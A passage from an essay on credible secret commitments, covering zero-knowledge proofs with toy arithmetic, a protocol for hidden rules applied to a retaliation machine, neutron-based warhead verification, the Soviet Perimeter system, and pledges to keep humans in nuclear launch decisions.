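The exchange reveals nothing, because the rival could have written the whole record alone. It could have started with the challenge 6 and the answer 1, then calculated that the first message had to be 12. Only the rival has reason to believe the record, because the rival knows that it chose the challenge after seeing the first message.

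This particular claim tells the rival that the envelope holds a 1, so the owner might as well have opened it. A more useful claim is that at least one of several envelopes holds a 1. Suppose the owner has also sealed a 0 as 18, which is 2⁶. In a method that Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers published in 1994, the owner runs the exchange for both envelopes at once. It may choose the two challenges itself, provided they add up to a number that the rival names after seeing the first messages. The owner forges the exchange for 18 in advance, using the challenge 4. If the rival names 10, the exchange for 13 has to use 6, and the owner can answer that honestly:

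| | Envelope 18 | Envelope 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **First message** | 8 | 12 |
| **Challenge** | 4 | 6 |
| **Answer** | 2 | 1 |
| **Check** | 3² = 8 × 18⁴ | 3¹ = 12 × 13⁶ |

Both checks succeed, and the rival can't tell which column is forged. An owner with a 0 in each envelope would have to forge both exchanges, which means choosing both challenges in advance. With large primes, the two challenges' sum would almost certainly differ from the rival's number.

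### Committing to rules that nobody else has read

Canetti and colleagues developed their protocol for sales and contracts. A seller normally commits to the rules of a sale by publishing them, but the rules can expose a trade secret. For example, a buyer who knows what the seller thinks of the market can often infer the seller's costs from the best posted price. The seller could instead give the rules to a trusted mediator, who would confirm that they were fair, apply them and never disclose them.

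Goethe tried something similar when he wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for the right to publish one of his poems. Canetti and colleagues take the story from a 1998 paper by Moldovanu and Tietzel. Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and invited the publisher to make an offer, but the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. Goethe had needed the lawyer because, as Moldovanu and Tietzel point out, a seller could otherwise renege on a secret price.

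The protocol does without the lawyer. It consists of three messages:

1. The designer of the rules sends a commitment to them, along with a zero-knowledge proof that they have the properties it claims. In a sale, these might be that no buyer can expect to lose by taking part, and that buyers do best by reporting honestly what the item is worth to them.
2. Each participant sends its bid or other report.
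3. The designer announces the outcome, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rules produce it from those reports.

Nobody except the designer sees the rules, even afterwards. Canetti and colleagues set four requirements for such a protocol:

- It is implementing if a designer who follows the instructions always gets the outcome its rules prescribe and always passes the checks.
- It is committing if the checks expose any other outcome. When they pass, the designer must have settled on rules with the claimed properties before sending the first message, and the outcome must be the one those rules give.
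- It is hiding if participants can't tell which of two sets of rules the designer is using, when both have the proven properties. They still mustn't be able to tell after the outcome, if both sets would have led to it.
- It is computationally unobtrusive if honest parties do little more work than they would with public rules, while a cheat would need vastly more computing power.

No protocol can be perfectly committing and perfectly hiding at once. If the published string fits only one set of rules, someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possible set. If the string fits several, a designer with the same power could find another set to switch to.

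Canetti and colleagues therefore promise that the rules stay "practically" hidden and fixed. They compare this to the lock icon in a web browser, which people take to mean that nobody else can read what they send. The icon's guarantee holds if certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard and if an eavesdropper has neither extraordinary luck nor extraordinary computing power, such as more than all the world's computers combined.

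The protocol uses a number, ε, to limit the chance that an attacker succeeds by luck. Someone trying to tell two sets of rules apart is right with a probability of at most ½ + ε, compared with ½ for a blind guess. A designer who breaks its commitment escapes the checks with a probability of at most ε. The users choose ε and the amount of computing power they want to guard against. Lowering ε or guarding against more computing power adds relatively little work for honest parties.

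Canetti and colleagues prove that, if the mathematical problems are hard, a protocol can meet all four requirements for any set of rules. The owner can seal every intermediate digit of a calculation and prove each step, so the rules can be as complicated as a computer program. A later section covers proofs of this kind for AI models. The simpler examples, with hidden prices, can run on a smartwatch.

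### A retaliation machine with a secret threshold

This example applies the protocol to deterrence, using invented numbers for illustration. As before, the defender's prize is worth 10 to the attacker, and a strike would cost the attacker 50. The machine adds up everything the attacker takes in a year and strikes once the total reaches a secret threshold of 6. Counting the total prevents the attacker from taking the whole prize in small slices.

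The number 6 is 0110 in four-digit binary. The defender seals each digit separately, publishes the envelopes 18, 13, 9 and 16, and then proves that the threshold is between 4 and 9. A four-digit binary number is at least 4 if its first or second digit is 1. The exchange with envelopes 18 and 13 proved this condition. The number is at most 9 if its first digit is 0, or if its second and third digits are both 0. The defender establishes this with two more proofs of the same kind.

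The attacker now knows that it can safely take 3, and that taking all 10 would bring a strike. If it considers the six possible thresholds equally likely, taking 4 has a 1 in 6 chance of bringing a strike, and is worth

5/6 × 4 − 1/6 × 50 = −5

Taking more is even worse for the attacker, so it stops at 3. If the defender had published its threshold of 6, the attacker would have taken 5. The defender could also have limited the attacker to 3 by adopting and publishing a threshold of 4, but the machine would then strike if the attacker took 4 or 5 by accident.

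Secrecy helps here only if the attacker takes low thresholds seriously. An attacker who reasons that a cautious defender would choose 9, to reduce the risk of an accidental strike, will take 8. The two sides can solve this by jointly drawing a random threshold that only the defender sees. Canetti and colleagues describe a suitable method for sales that involve chance. The defender seals a random binary digit in one envelope and the opposite digit in another, and proves that the two differ. The attacker chooses which envelope to use but can't see inside either. Repeating this for each digit produces a random number as long as at least one side chose at random. The defender can then prove that it derived the threshold from that number by an agreed formula.

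After an incident, the defender proves that the machine followed the rule. Suppose the attacker has taken 5 and the machine has not responded. The defender must then prove that the threshold is at least 6. In four-digit binary, this means that the first or second digit is 1 and that the first or third digit is 1. If the threshold is 6 (0110), the defender can prove both conditions. If it is 5 (0101), the defender cannot prove the second, and the attacker learns that the machine failed to respond when it should have.

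If the attacker had taken 7 and the machine had struck, the defender could also prove that the threshold was at most 7. This would support the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs, because it would show that the machine doesn't strike a rival who stays below the threshold.

### What the proofs leave open

When the machine doesn't strike at 5, the attacker learns that it can safely take 5 again, as it would from testing any fixed threshold. It would learn just as much from a trusted mediator who announced only "no strike", so the leak comes from the outcome rather than the proof. Canetti and colleagues promise to hide only what the outcome doesn't reveal, and they note that an outcome can reveal a lot. In one family of auction rules, a single outcome, together with the bids, is enough to recover every hidden weight in the rules. The defender could limit the damage by drawing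 and sealing a new threshold each year.

The proof also doesn't show that the policy's input is accurate. Buyers in a sale know what they bid, but a retaliation machine's input comes from its owner's sensors, and the two sides may disagree about it. A defender who would rather not strike could claim that the attacker had taken 5 when it had taken 7, and then prove, correctly, that the policy requires no response to a total of 5. An attacker could get the same result by blinding the sensors, even if the defender is honest.

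The proof also doesn't connect the calculation to a launcher. The defender could run the committed rule on an office computer and produce valid proofs for years while the missile silo was empty. The trick that stops the trigger nine times in ten would still work. Of the three verification questions, the protocol answers the first, whether the policy is what its owner says, for the properties the owner has chosen to prove. It can expose a wrong response afterwards, but it can't show in advance that the machine is connected or that nobody can switch it off.

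Some properties are also hard to state precisely enough to prove. Canetti and colleagues exclude cases where someone wants to check the spirit of a law rather than its letter. "Strikes only if the total reaches 6" is a statement about numbers, but "strikes only in self-defence" would first need a formal definition that both governments accepted.

The protocol exposes a broken commitment but doesn't prevent the breach. A designer who breaks the rules fails a public check, so others can punish the designer. A seller, for example, might face a lawsuit. But a defender who still controls the launcher will accept exposure rather than strike back unless the penalty for exposure exceeds 40, the same penalty that an off switch would need. By making cheating visible, the protocol can strengthen a commitment that already has a penalty behind it, but the penalty must come from elsewhere.

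### If the mathematics fails

Nobody has proved that the problems behind these protocols are hard. The threshold example depends on discrete logarithms being hard to calculate, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate them. The general protocol can rest on any of four assumptions, including one about RSA, a widely used encryption system, and one about "learning with errors", a problem connected with lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

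In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the American standards institute NIST, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. The main NIST post-quantum standards rest on a form of learning with errors, so by the companies' account the weaknesses don't affect that form. Readers can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses concern discrete logarithms, RSA or the problems behind the other two assumptions.

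Such a weakness would affect a commitment differently depending on the type of envelope. In the toy example, 13 fits 0 and 1 equally well, so no amount of computing power can reveal which one is inside. If discrete logarithms became easy to compute, the digit would stay secret, but the owner could open the envelope as either a 0 or a 1. Halpern and colleagues use the opposite type, in which each string fits only one choice. The owner can never switch, but a rival with unlimited computing power could read the choice.

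The first type therefore puts the rival at risk, and the second puts the owner at risk. The owner's risk lasts longer because a rival can store the published string for decades and read it once someone finds a method, which matters if the owner still uses the same threshold. The rival's risk ends when the owner reveals the envelope's contents, since the owner gains nothing by later learning how to open it to show something different.

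A rival also has to ask who may already know of a weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI reported theirs to the US government and restricted access to them. A state considering an American commitment based on discrete logarithms couldn't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affected the commitment. It could insist on mathematics like that of the post-quantum standards, but it would then rely on American companies' assurance that this mathematics doesn't share the weaknesses.

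Public attempts to break a scheme provide better evidence. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries, rather than from an absence of attacks. She was responding partly to separate findings on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November. By her account, the new attack applies to certain structured lattices and would need astronomical quantum resources to threaten systems now in use, and it doesn't weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Such scrutiny works only if the people who find an attack publish it, and a rival who could read or forge an opponent's commitments would have a strong incentive to keep the attack secret.

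### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Digital proofs apply only to data and computation, but physicists have worked out a way to prove a fact about a secret physical object. Nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, and inspectors can check those limits by counting silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering stored warheads would require inspectors to confirm that each one was genuine without learning its design.

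*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes the usual proposal for verifying warheads, an "information barrier". A machine measures the warhead and shows only a green or a red light. The host must be sure the machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure the host, who normally keeps it between visits, hasn't tampered with it. If the machine tests for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, the host also knows exactly which frauds it will miss.

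They proposed never measuring the secret at all, and illustrated this with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If the bags differed, Alice could make up the difference in one pair of buckets, but she would have only a 1 in 10 chance that Bob left that pair uninspected.

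For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam hits the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The 2012 design started the detectors at random counts. The later version, published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), starts them at counts that form what Glaser and Goldston (2015) call a "negative" of the warhead's image.

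Suppose each detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way. A genuine warhead lets 700 through to one detector and 400 to another. The host secretly preloads the first with 500 counts and the second with 800, so after the test the inspector sees 1,200 on both, the same as if there had been no warhead. A fake that let 800 neutrons through to the first detector would raise its reading to 1,300.

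Real counts vary at random, but this variation gives nothing away either, because the randomness in the preload and in the measurement adds up to exactly what a plain count of 1,200 would show. The inspector could have simulated such a result at home, just as the rival in Schnorr's method could have written the record alone.

A host could try to preload the detectors to suit a fake warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a defence in which the inspection includes at least one reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile. The host prepares one set of detectors for each object, and the inspector assigns the sets at random. With one reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of passing a round. Glaser and Goldston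 put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

With one reference and nine fakes, the host's best plan is to bring nine sets of detectors preloaded to match the fakes and one preloaded to match the reference. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of pairing the reference with its matching set, and then everything looks genuine. If each wrong assignment had a 10 per cent chance of passing anyway, the host would escape detection at most 19 per cent of the time, and repeating the test would reduce that further. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because when a preload doesn't match its object, the picture is no longer flat and begins to show real features of what is inside.

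Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood. They used seven detectors filled with superheated droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors have no electronics for either side to tamper with. The team preloaded them with the negative of a reference pattern, then ran ten exposures for each of five arrangements and added up the bubbles. The expected total was about 1,190 per detector.

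The arrangement that matched the reference gave a flat count, apart from the expected random variation. The test easily detected three fakes, in which the researchers swapped the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggested using a stricter criterion or repeating the test for differences of this size.

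The experiment used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. Philippe and colleagues called for further work with nuclear materials, other energies and higher bubble counts. The method also proves only that objects match. An inspector could in principle use something like it to confirm that ten control units for a retaliation machine were identical, but would still need another reason to believe the reference unit worked.

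In 2015, before the experiment, the American Physical Society reported in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that there had been little progress since the *Nature* paper, and little need for any. Goldston described the situation as "Wait and Hurry Up", reversing the army's "hurry up and wait".

Other researchers have since proposed alternatives. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (MIT, 2016) combines a scan of an object's shape and isotopes with a physical way of scrambling the result, without electronics or software. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) uses lower-energy neutrons to compare the fissile part of a weapon with a trusted template. In simulations, this could authenticate an object such as a hollow sphere, but the simulations did not settle how far small differences between genuine warheads would weaken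 the test or expose secrets.

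## The Perimeter system and pledges to keep a human in nuclear decisions

Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, is the closest real counterpart to the retaliation machine in these examples. The Soviet Union built it to get a launch order to its missiles after an American attack had killed everyone who would normally give one, then hid it from the Americans. Development began in 1974, and the system entered service in January 1985. Soviet leaders particularly feared the American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* puts their flight time to Moscow at six minutes.

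One of the fullest public descriptions is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the nuclear-forces analyst Pavel Podvig. The chapter acknowledges in its notes that there is almost no information about the Russian command system. It draws on a few published works, mainly by the American analyst Bruce Blair and by Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter. Accounts that seem to confirm one another may therefore rely on the same few people.

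### From the preliminary command to the silos

In outline, retaliation after the loss of the leadership would go as follows.

1. The Soviet leader issues a preliminary command. This connects the links of the command system so that they can carry a launch order, but it launches nothing. The leader would normally issue it after satellites or radars had reported an attack, though it could come earlier in a crisis. Probably at the same time, the leader authorises the command centres to retaliate on their own if they are cut off.
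2. Equipment at a command centre checks whether it can still reach the leadership. If it can, the decision stays with the leaders.
3. Sensors check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using signs such as seismic shocks, flashes of light, radiation and air pressure.
4. If contact is gone and the sensors have registered explosions, a duty crew in a protected bunker can order a launch. Beudot describes a crew of three officers.
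5. Command missiles take off. They carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and for 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and the codes over the missile fields.
6. Missiles in surviving silos receive the order and launch without any action by their own crews. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

Requiring prior authorisation, lost contact and confirmed explosions protects against a launch caused by one faulty sensor, but a rival could stop the process by preventing any one of these conditions from being met. For example, if a rival could imitate the leadership's side of the link, the equipment would register that the leaders were alive and the crew would never receive its authority. The purported American programme CANOPY WING included false commands in simulated voices, which might have been used for this.

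One nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, might both cut off contact with the leadership and trigger the sensors that confirm an explosion. If the leader had already issued the preliminary command and the authorisation, only the duty crew could then prevent a full strike.

### Automated or automatic

Much of the argument about Perimeter depends on the difference between "automated" and "automatic". In an automated mode, machines collect evidence and carry messages, but a person has to act before the command missiles launch. In an automatic mode, a person arms the system in advance, and it launches the missiles without another human decision once the conditions are met. Step 6 happens automatically in both modes, which has added to the confusion.

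Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave American readers an early public account of the system, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials corroborated key details. Blair wrote that a small team in the bunker carried out certain mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, recounts that Blair's source, Yarynich, later clarified that this crew, which he called a "last layer of sanity", still made the final decision.

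Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter that needed no decision from the crew. According to the 2001 chapter, the original plan let the leader activate the system at the first signs of an attack. The command missiles would then launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. A leader who was unsure about a warning could have started the countdown and cancelled it later. The planners rejected this version because they might be unable to stop it, and by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed it.

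Fully automatic retaliation still had supporters in 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for it had received too little attention. Under the proposal, the leadership would have switched to this mode when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially notified the adversary. The memorandum is good evidence that the system did not run automatically at the time, since Belyakov would not have complained about the neglect of something already in use. Khodorkovsky reports Podvig's view that no document shows the Soviet system ever running in a fully automatic mode.

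In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig nevertheless doubts that it matters much whether an officer in the bunker sees a red light and turns a key, or the signal from the light goes straight to the key's circuit. The journalist David Hoffman, whose history of the system Beudot draws on, thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button. Yarynich thought the officers might refuse even during a real attack, because retaliation would be pointless with half the globe already destroyed.

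An incident from the 1970s suggests that Soviet officers did not always act mechanically. The Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness as the procedure required. The others recognised the error. But that order looked wrong to them, and a bunker crew that had lost contact with Moscow and whose instruments showed nuclear explosions would have much less reason to suspect a mistake.

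The crew's possible doubts do little to weaken deterrence. In the running example, the attacker is deterred if retaliation is more than 1 in 6 likely. Even if the crew refused to launch four times in five, the attack would be worth −2 to the attacker, provided everything else worked. An automatic mode would make retaliation much more likely than it needs to be to deter this attacker, and would remove the last person who could catch an error.

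### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who spoke at length with Yarynich, gave several reasons for the secrecy in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009). The simplest was that the Soviets were habitually secretive. Thompson also thought that the United States would have had a better chance of disabling, tricking or destroying a system it knew about. Finally, he said that Perimeter's builders wanted it to restrain Soviet leaders rather than serve as a classic deterrent. Without it, in his account, leaders who had only minutes before an attack could kill them might launch on a false warning.

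A small calculation shows how this restraint would work. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is real, and let *r* be the chance that Soviet forces could still retaliate if the leader waited and the attack arrived. Suppose the leader considers launching on a false alarm exactly as bad as failing to answer a real attack. Launching at once is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*. Waiting ends in failure with probability *q* × (1 − *r*). The leader therefore launches if

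1 − *q* < *q* × (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 10 per cent, the leader launches when the warning seems more than about 53 per cent likely to be real. If Perimeter raises *r* to 90 per cent, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent. The effect depends only on what Soviet leaders believe about their own system, so the Americans don't need to know anything. Here the leaders themselves need answers to the three verification questions, and they can inspect the machine without revealing anything to a rival.

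The historical evidence for this account is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In January 1995, ten years after Perimeter entered service, a rocket set off a false alarm in Russia. President Yeltsin and the other holders of the nuclear briefcases followed its flight on their terminals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the Russians took about eight minutes to realise their mistake, which left perhaps two minutes before the deadline for deciding on a response. Perimeter may have made waiting easier, but Russian leaders still faced a deadline. Russian officials later said that the West had exaggerated the incident.

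Sources also disagree about how much restraint Soviet leaders needed. Beudot writes that Soviet policy before Perimeter was to launch on warning, and the 2001 chapter treats launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine. Podvig now writes that, since the early 1970s, the primary plan had been to ride out an attack and then retaliate. If that is right, Perimeter is better described as one of the things that made an existing plan workable than as a way to prevent hasty launches.

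The need to protect the system from attack is an easier reason for secrecy to accept, but it justifies keeping less secret. Jones (2019), in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, observes that a country facing an imminent nuclear strike might prevent it, or suffer less from it, by stopping the enemy from using its nuclear forces, but warns that the target might respond in unexpected ways. An American planner would therefore have wanted to know Perimeter's radio frequencies, the sites of its antennas and the conditions that released the crew. The Soviet Union could have announced that the system existed without revealing any of these details. During the Cold War the United States kept an airborne command post flying so that it could retaliate if it lost Washington, and, as Thompson pointed out, it told the Soviet Union about the aircraft to deter a strike.

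Even a bare announcement would have had some drawback, because American intelligence would have learned what to look for. A moving aircraft can survive such a search better than a buried antenna can.

These reasons face the objection from the opening section that a secret threat cannot deter. The objection is correct about Perimeter itself, because senior American officials who had not heard of the system could not have taken it into account. George Shultz, who was secretary of state when it entered service, was not told of it. When Thompson described it to the former CIA director James Woolsey, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009).

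How much the Soviet Union lost by keeping Perimeter secret depends on what American planners already expected. If they thought Soviet forces had a 40 per cent chance of striking back even after losing their leaders, an attack in the example would be worth −14, and the Soviet Union would gain nothing essential by announcing Perimeter. If they put the chance at 10 per cent, the attack would seem worth 4, and they would go on thinking so until the Soviet Union launched its missiles. The higher figure seems more realistic because, by Beudot's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles in 1985, with well over 6,000 warheads, and an attacker would have had to disable nearly all of the launchers.

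But Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared that an attack on the leadership might work. If they believed that the Americans agreed, they had the strongest reason to announce the system and chose not to. Either they thought American planners were less confident than that, or they never thought the matter through as a problem of deterrence. Belyakov evidently had thought it through, since the memorandum pairs the automatic mode with notification. The system could restrain its owners in secret, but it could frighten a rival only if the rival knew about it.

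### What outsiders could see

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what seemed a routine test. According to Blair's later reconstruction, the Soviet general staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the missile unlock codes and enabled the station to act on its own. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile took off and relayed the order to a second missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards a test area in Kamchatka.

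The Americans had seen both missiles but didn't realize that one had launched the other. To anyone who didn't suspect this, the launches looked like two ordinary tests, so seeing them gave no one reason to think such a system was more likely to exist. American intelligence also failed to detect the few occasions on which the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on high alert, according to the notes to the 2001 chapter.

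Russian leaders have since been willing to publicize the system's physical protection. In November 2020 President Putin announced a command post able to withstand a nuclear attack, and The Moscow Times (2020) recalled reports of Perimeter in its coverage. A rival can learn from such an announcement that somebody or something will survive to give an order, but not what the order depends on.

In September 2026 the *Sunday Times*, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, published a much more detailed picture. They reported on Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its reporters collected more than two million procurement documents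 from a public Russian database during 2024. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the reporters got round this by running automated downloads through servers in Russia and two neighbouring countries.

The documents show intensive work from 2018. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises the findings:

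- Investigators calculated that the military had bought about 20,000 tonnes of steel for the site.
- In 2020 alone, contractors used 361 kilometres of cable, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units.
- The papers mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.
- Satellite images show a new road and large heaps of excavated rock.

These purchases don't show what the bunker is for, so the investigators relied largely on articles by Russian officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter, wrote in 2022 that work was under way at the site to put the system's automation on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. Khalin has also written that, after the upgrade, the system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode", and in 2026 he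 described a technical capability for an automatic retaliatory strike.

The investigators concluded that Russia had revived Dead Hand. Podvig replied that the system had never been deactivated. Construction of the bunker began in 1982, according to a poster on the history of the site's military unit that the Dossier Center itself found. Podvig thinks the poster leaves no doubt that the bunker has been operating for some time. He accepts that Russia has recently completed a significant upgrade, but sees no sign that the bunker's function has changed. The bunker is one of many reserve command posts, and Perimeter, strictly speaking, is one of many ways of sending orders from such posts to the missiles.

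Podvig also considers the automatic mode nothing new, since the capability existed in the 1980s. This seems to contradict a 2006 statement, quoted by The Insider, that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Both can be true if the earlier remark was about the command missiles and the later one is about the larger command system, whose rules could in principle run without a crew. The answer to whether Russia has an automatic mode therefore depends on what the speaker includes in "Perimeter".

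In Ikodinović's *Тајни бункер, „мртва рука“ и ново руско нуклеарно оружје* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik Serbia dismissed foreign reports of a renewed bunker and a reactivated system as disinformation. A retired general, however, has advertised an automatic mode in a veterans' newspaper. A government that wanted to deter rivals through automation would be unlikely to announce it this way.

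The investigation does not fully answer any of the three verification questions. Khalin's articles bear on what the policy is, but they describe what the equipment can do, not what Russia's leaders have ordered it to do. No document shows which mode is running. A system with two modes presumably has some way to switch between them, which suggests the owner can change the policy. The steel and cable are convincing evidence of money spent, but in signalling models they are sunk costs and do not show that anyone's hands are tied.

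However, the investigation exposed much that an attacker could use. Danwatch's collection includes hundreds of original floor plans of Russian missile bases. Details of exits, ventilation and power supply would help an attacker seal or disable a bunker, but they don't show whether an officer inside must approve a launch. Western intelligence services have watched the mountain since the Cold War and may have learned little from the reports. Even so, Russia has lost some secrecy without gaining credibility for any particular policy.

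### Promises that a human will decide

Several governments have promised not to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting artificial intelligence into nuclear command systems. More than a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against.

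A government that pledges human control must prove to its rival that a person can stop the system. This reverses the earlier problem, where the owner of an automatic retaliation system wants its rival to believe that nobody can stop it, because an off switch would ruin the threat.

It is unclear what the promises rule out. Perimeter with a duty crew satisfies any of them. Perimeter in automatic mode might satisfy the American-Chinese wording too, because a leader would have decided to switch it on, and a lawyer could call that the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording is stricter because it covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. Podvig worries more about automation at the informing stage, in assessing early-warning data and, in Russia, in issuing the preliminary command. A president who has a few minutes to approve a computer's conclusion is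 in the loop, but may do little more than the officer with the red light.

The human in these pledges also need not be a head of government. Blair wrote in 1993 that American commanders had long held authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions close to Perimeter's. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed that they continued. He also wrote that, contrary to a widespread belief, the military establishments of both countries held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. A government could therefore keep the literal terms of its pledge while its rival was badly mistaken about which people had control.

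Even if two governments agreed on a definition, each would still have to find out whether the other's system matches it. Outsiders can already observe some of the testing. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of American testing requirements, lists annual launches commanded from the air and twice-yearly simulated launches of Minuteman missiles. But the American military keeps the performance figures secret, and its methods for assessing components that use AI remain opaque. The Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* counts fourteen states with nuclear command systems, finds no common standards for how these should perform, and suggests that the states could communicate and cooperate on such standards.

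Observers at a launch exercise could confirm that a crew exists and turns its keys, but not that a launch requires the keys. The difference between Podvig's two bunkers is a single connection between the warning light and the key circuit. To rule out that connection, an inspector would have to trace the wiring and read the software from the sensors to the transmitter, and would learn where an attacker could cut the system. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe here because the components that would prove human control are the ones an attacker most needs to find.

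The cryptographic proofs described earlier could narrow the inspection but not replace it. A government could commit cryptographically to its launch software and prove that the program sends no order until it receives a secret code. But the proof couldn't show that a person entered the code, because a second computer could store it and enter it automatically.

Human control is even harder to verify if a system becomes automatic only in a crisis. Belyakov's proposal would have put the Soviet system into automatic mode only when war seemed imminent. If Russia's equipment has the two modes that Khalin describes, an inspector could visit in peacetime, find officers with full authority to refuse, and correctly report that Russia was keeping a promise of human control. A leader could then switch to automatic mode in a crisis, after the inspectors had left. Inspectors would therefore have to show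 that the equipment has no automatic mode, not just that it is off.

Outsiders learned what they know about Perimeter's crew mostly from personal testimony rather than inspections. Yarynich talked to American researchers at some personal risk, and ABC News relayed Thompson's account of a Russian official who had also spoken to Americans and died after a mysterious fall down a flight of stairs. Such testimony can reveal what the officers were supposed to do, which satellites can't show. But it goes out of date, and the upgraded bunker may work differently from the 1980s system Yarynich described.

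Despite weak verification, a rival can reasonably believe these pledges, at least in peacetime, because they commit the other side to what it probably wants to do anyway. In Bagwell's model, noisy inspection is a problem because the owner would secretly prefer a different policy. But most leaders have little wish to hand a nuclear launch to a machine, and Soviet planners rejected the automatic version though no treaty or promise required it.

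That reassurance weakens when a government fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) describes deterrence as resting on a credible guarantee that American forces can strike under any circumstances. If retaliation needs one person's consent, an attacker can prevent it by killing or isolating that person, and a government that proves it needs this consent reveals whom to target. Perimeter's crewed version addressed this by putting people who could give consent under a mountain. As a result, a few junior officers, whom no foreign government could observe, might have to decide whether to destroy the United States.

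## Experiments on how people respond to automated threats

The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, so we can't learn from its history how a rival would react to a known automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz presented British voters and politicians with a hypothetical threat of this kind in three surveys. Other researchers have run war games in which teams could disable an opponent's nuclear command system, and laboratory games in which one player observes another's commitment with some random error.

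### A Russian threat over Estonia

The surveys describe a crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain and its NATO allies have promised to defend. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. The warning comes in three versions:

- **Ambiguous.** Putin tells NATO to hold back and notes that Russian radar and satellites could detect an attack, but does not mention using nuclear weapons.
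- **Human-controlled.** At the first sign of such an attack, Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Putin would make the final decision.
- **Automated.** The threat is the same, but Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch the weapon as soon as its sensors detected the attack. A computer would make the final decision.

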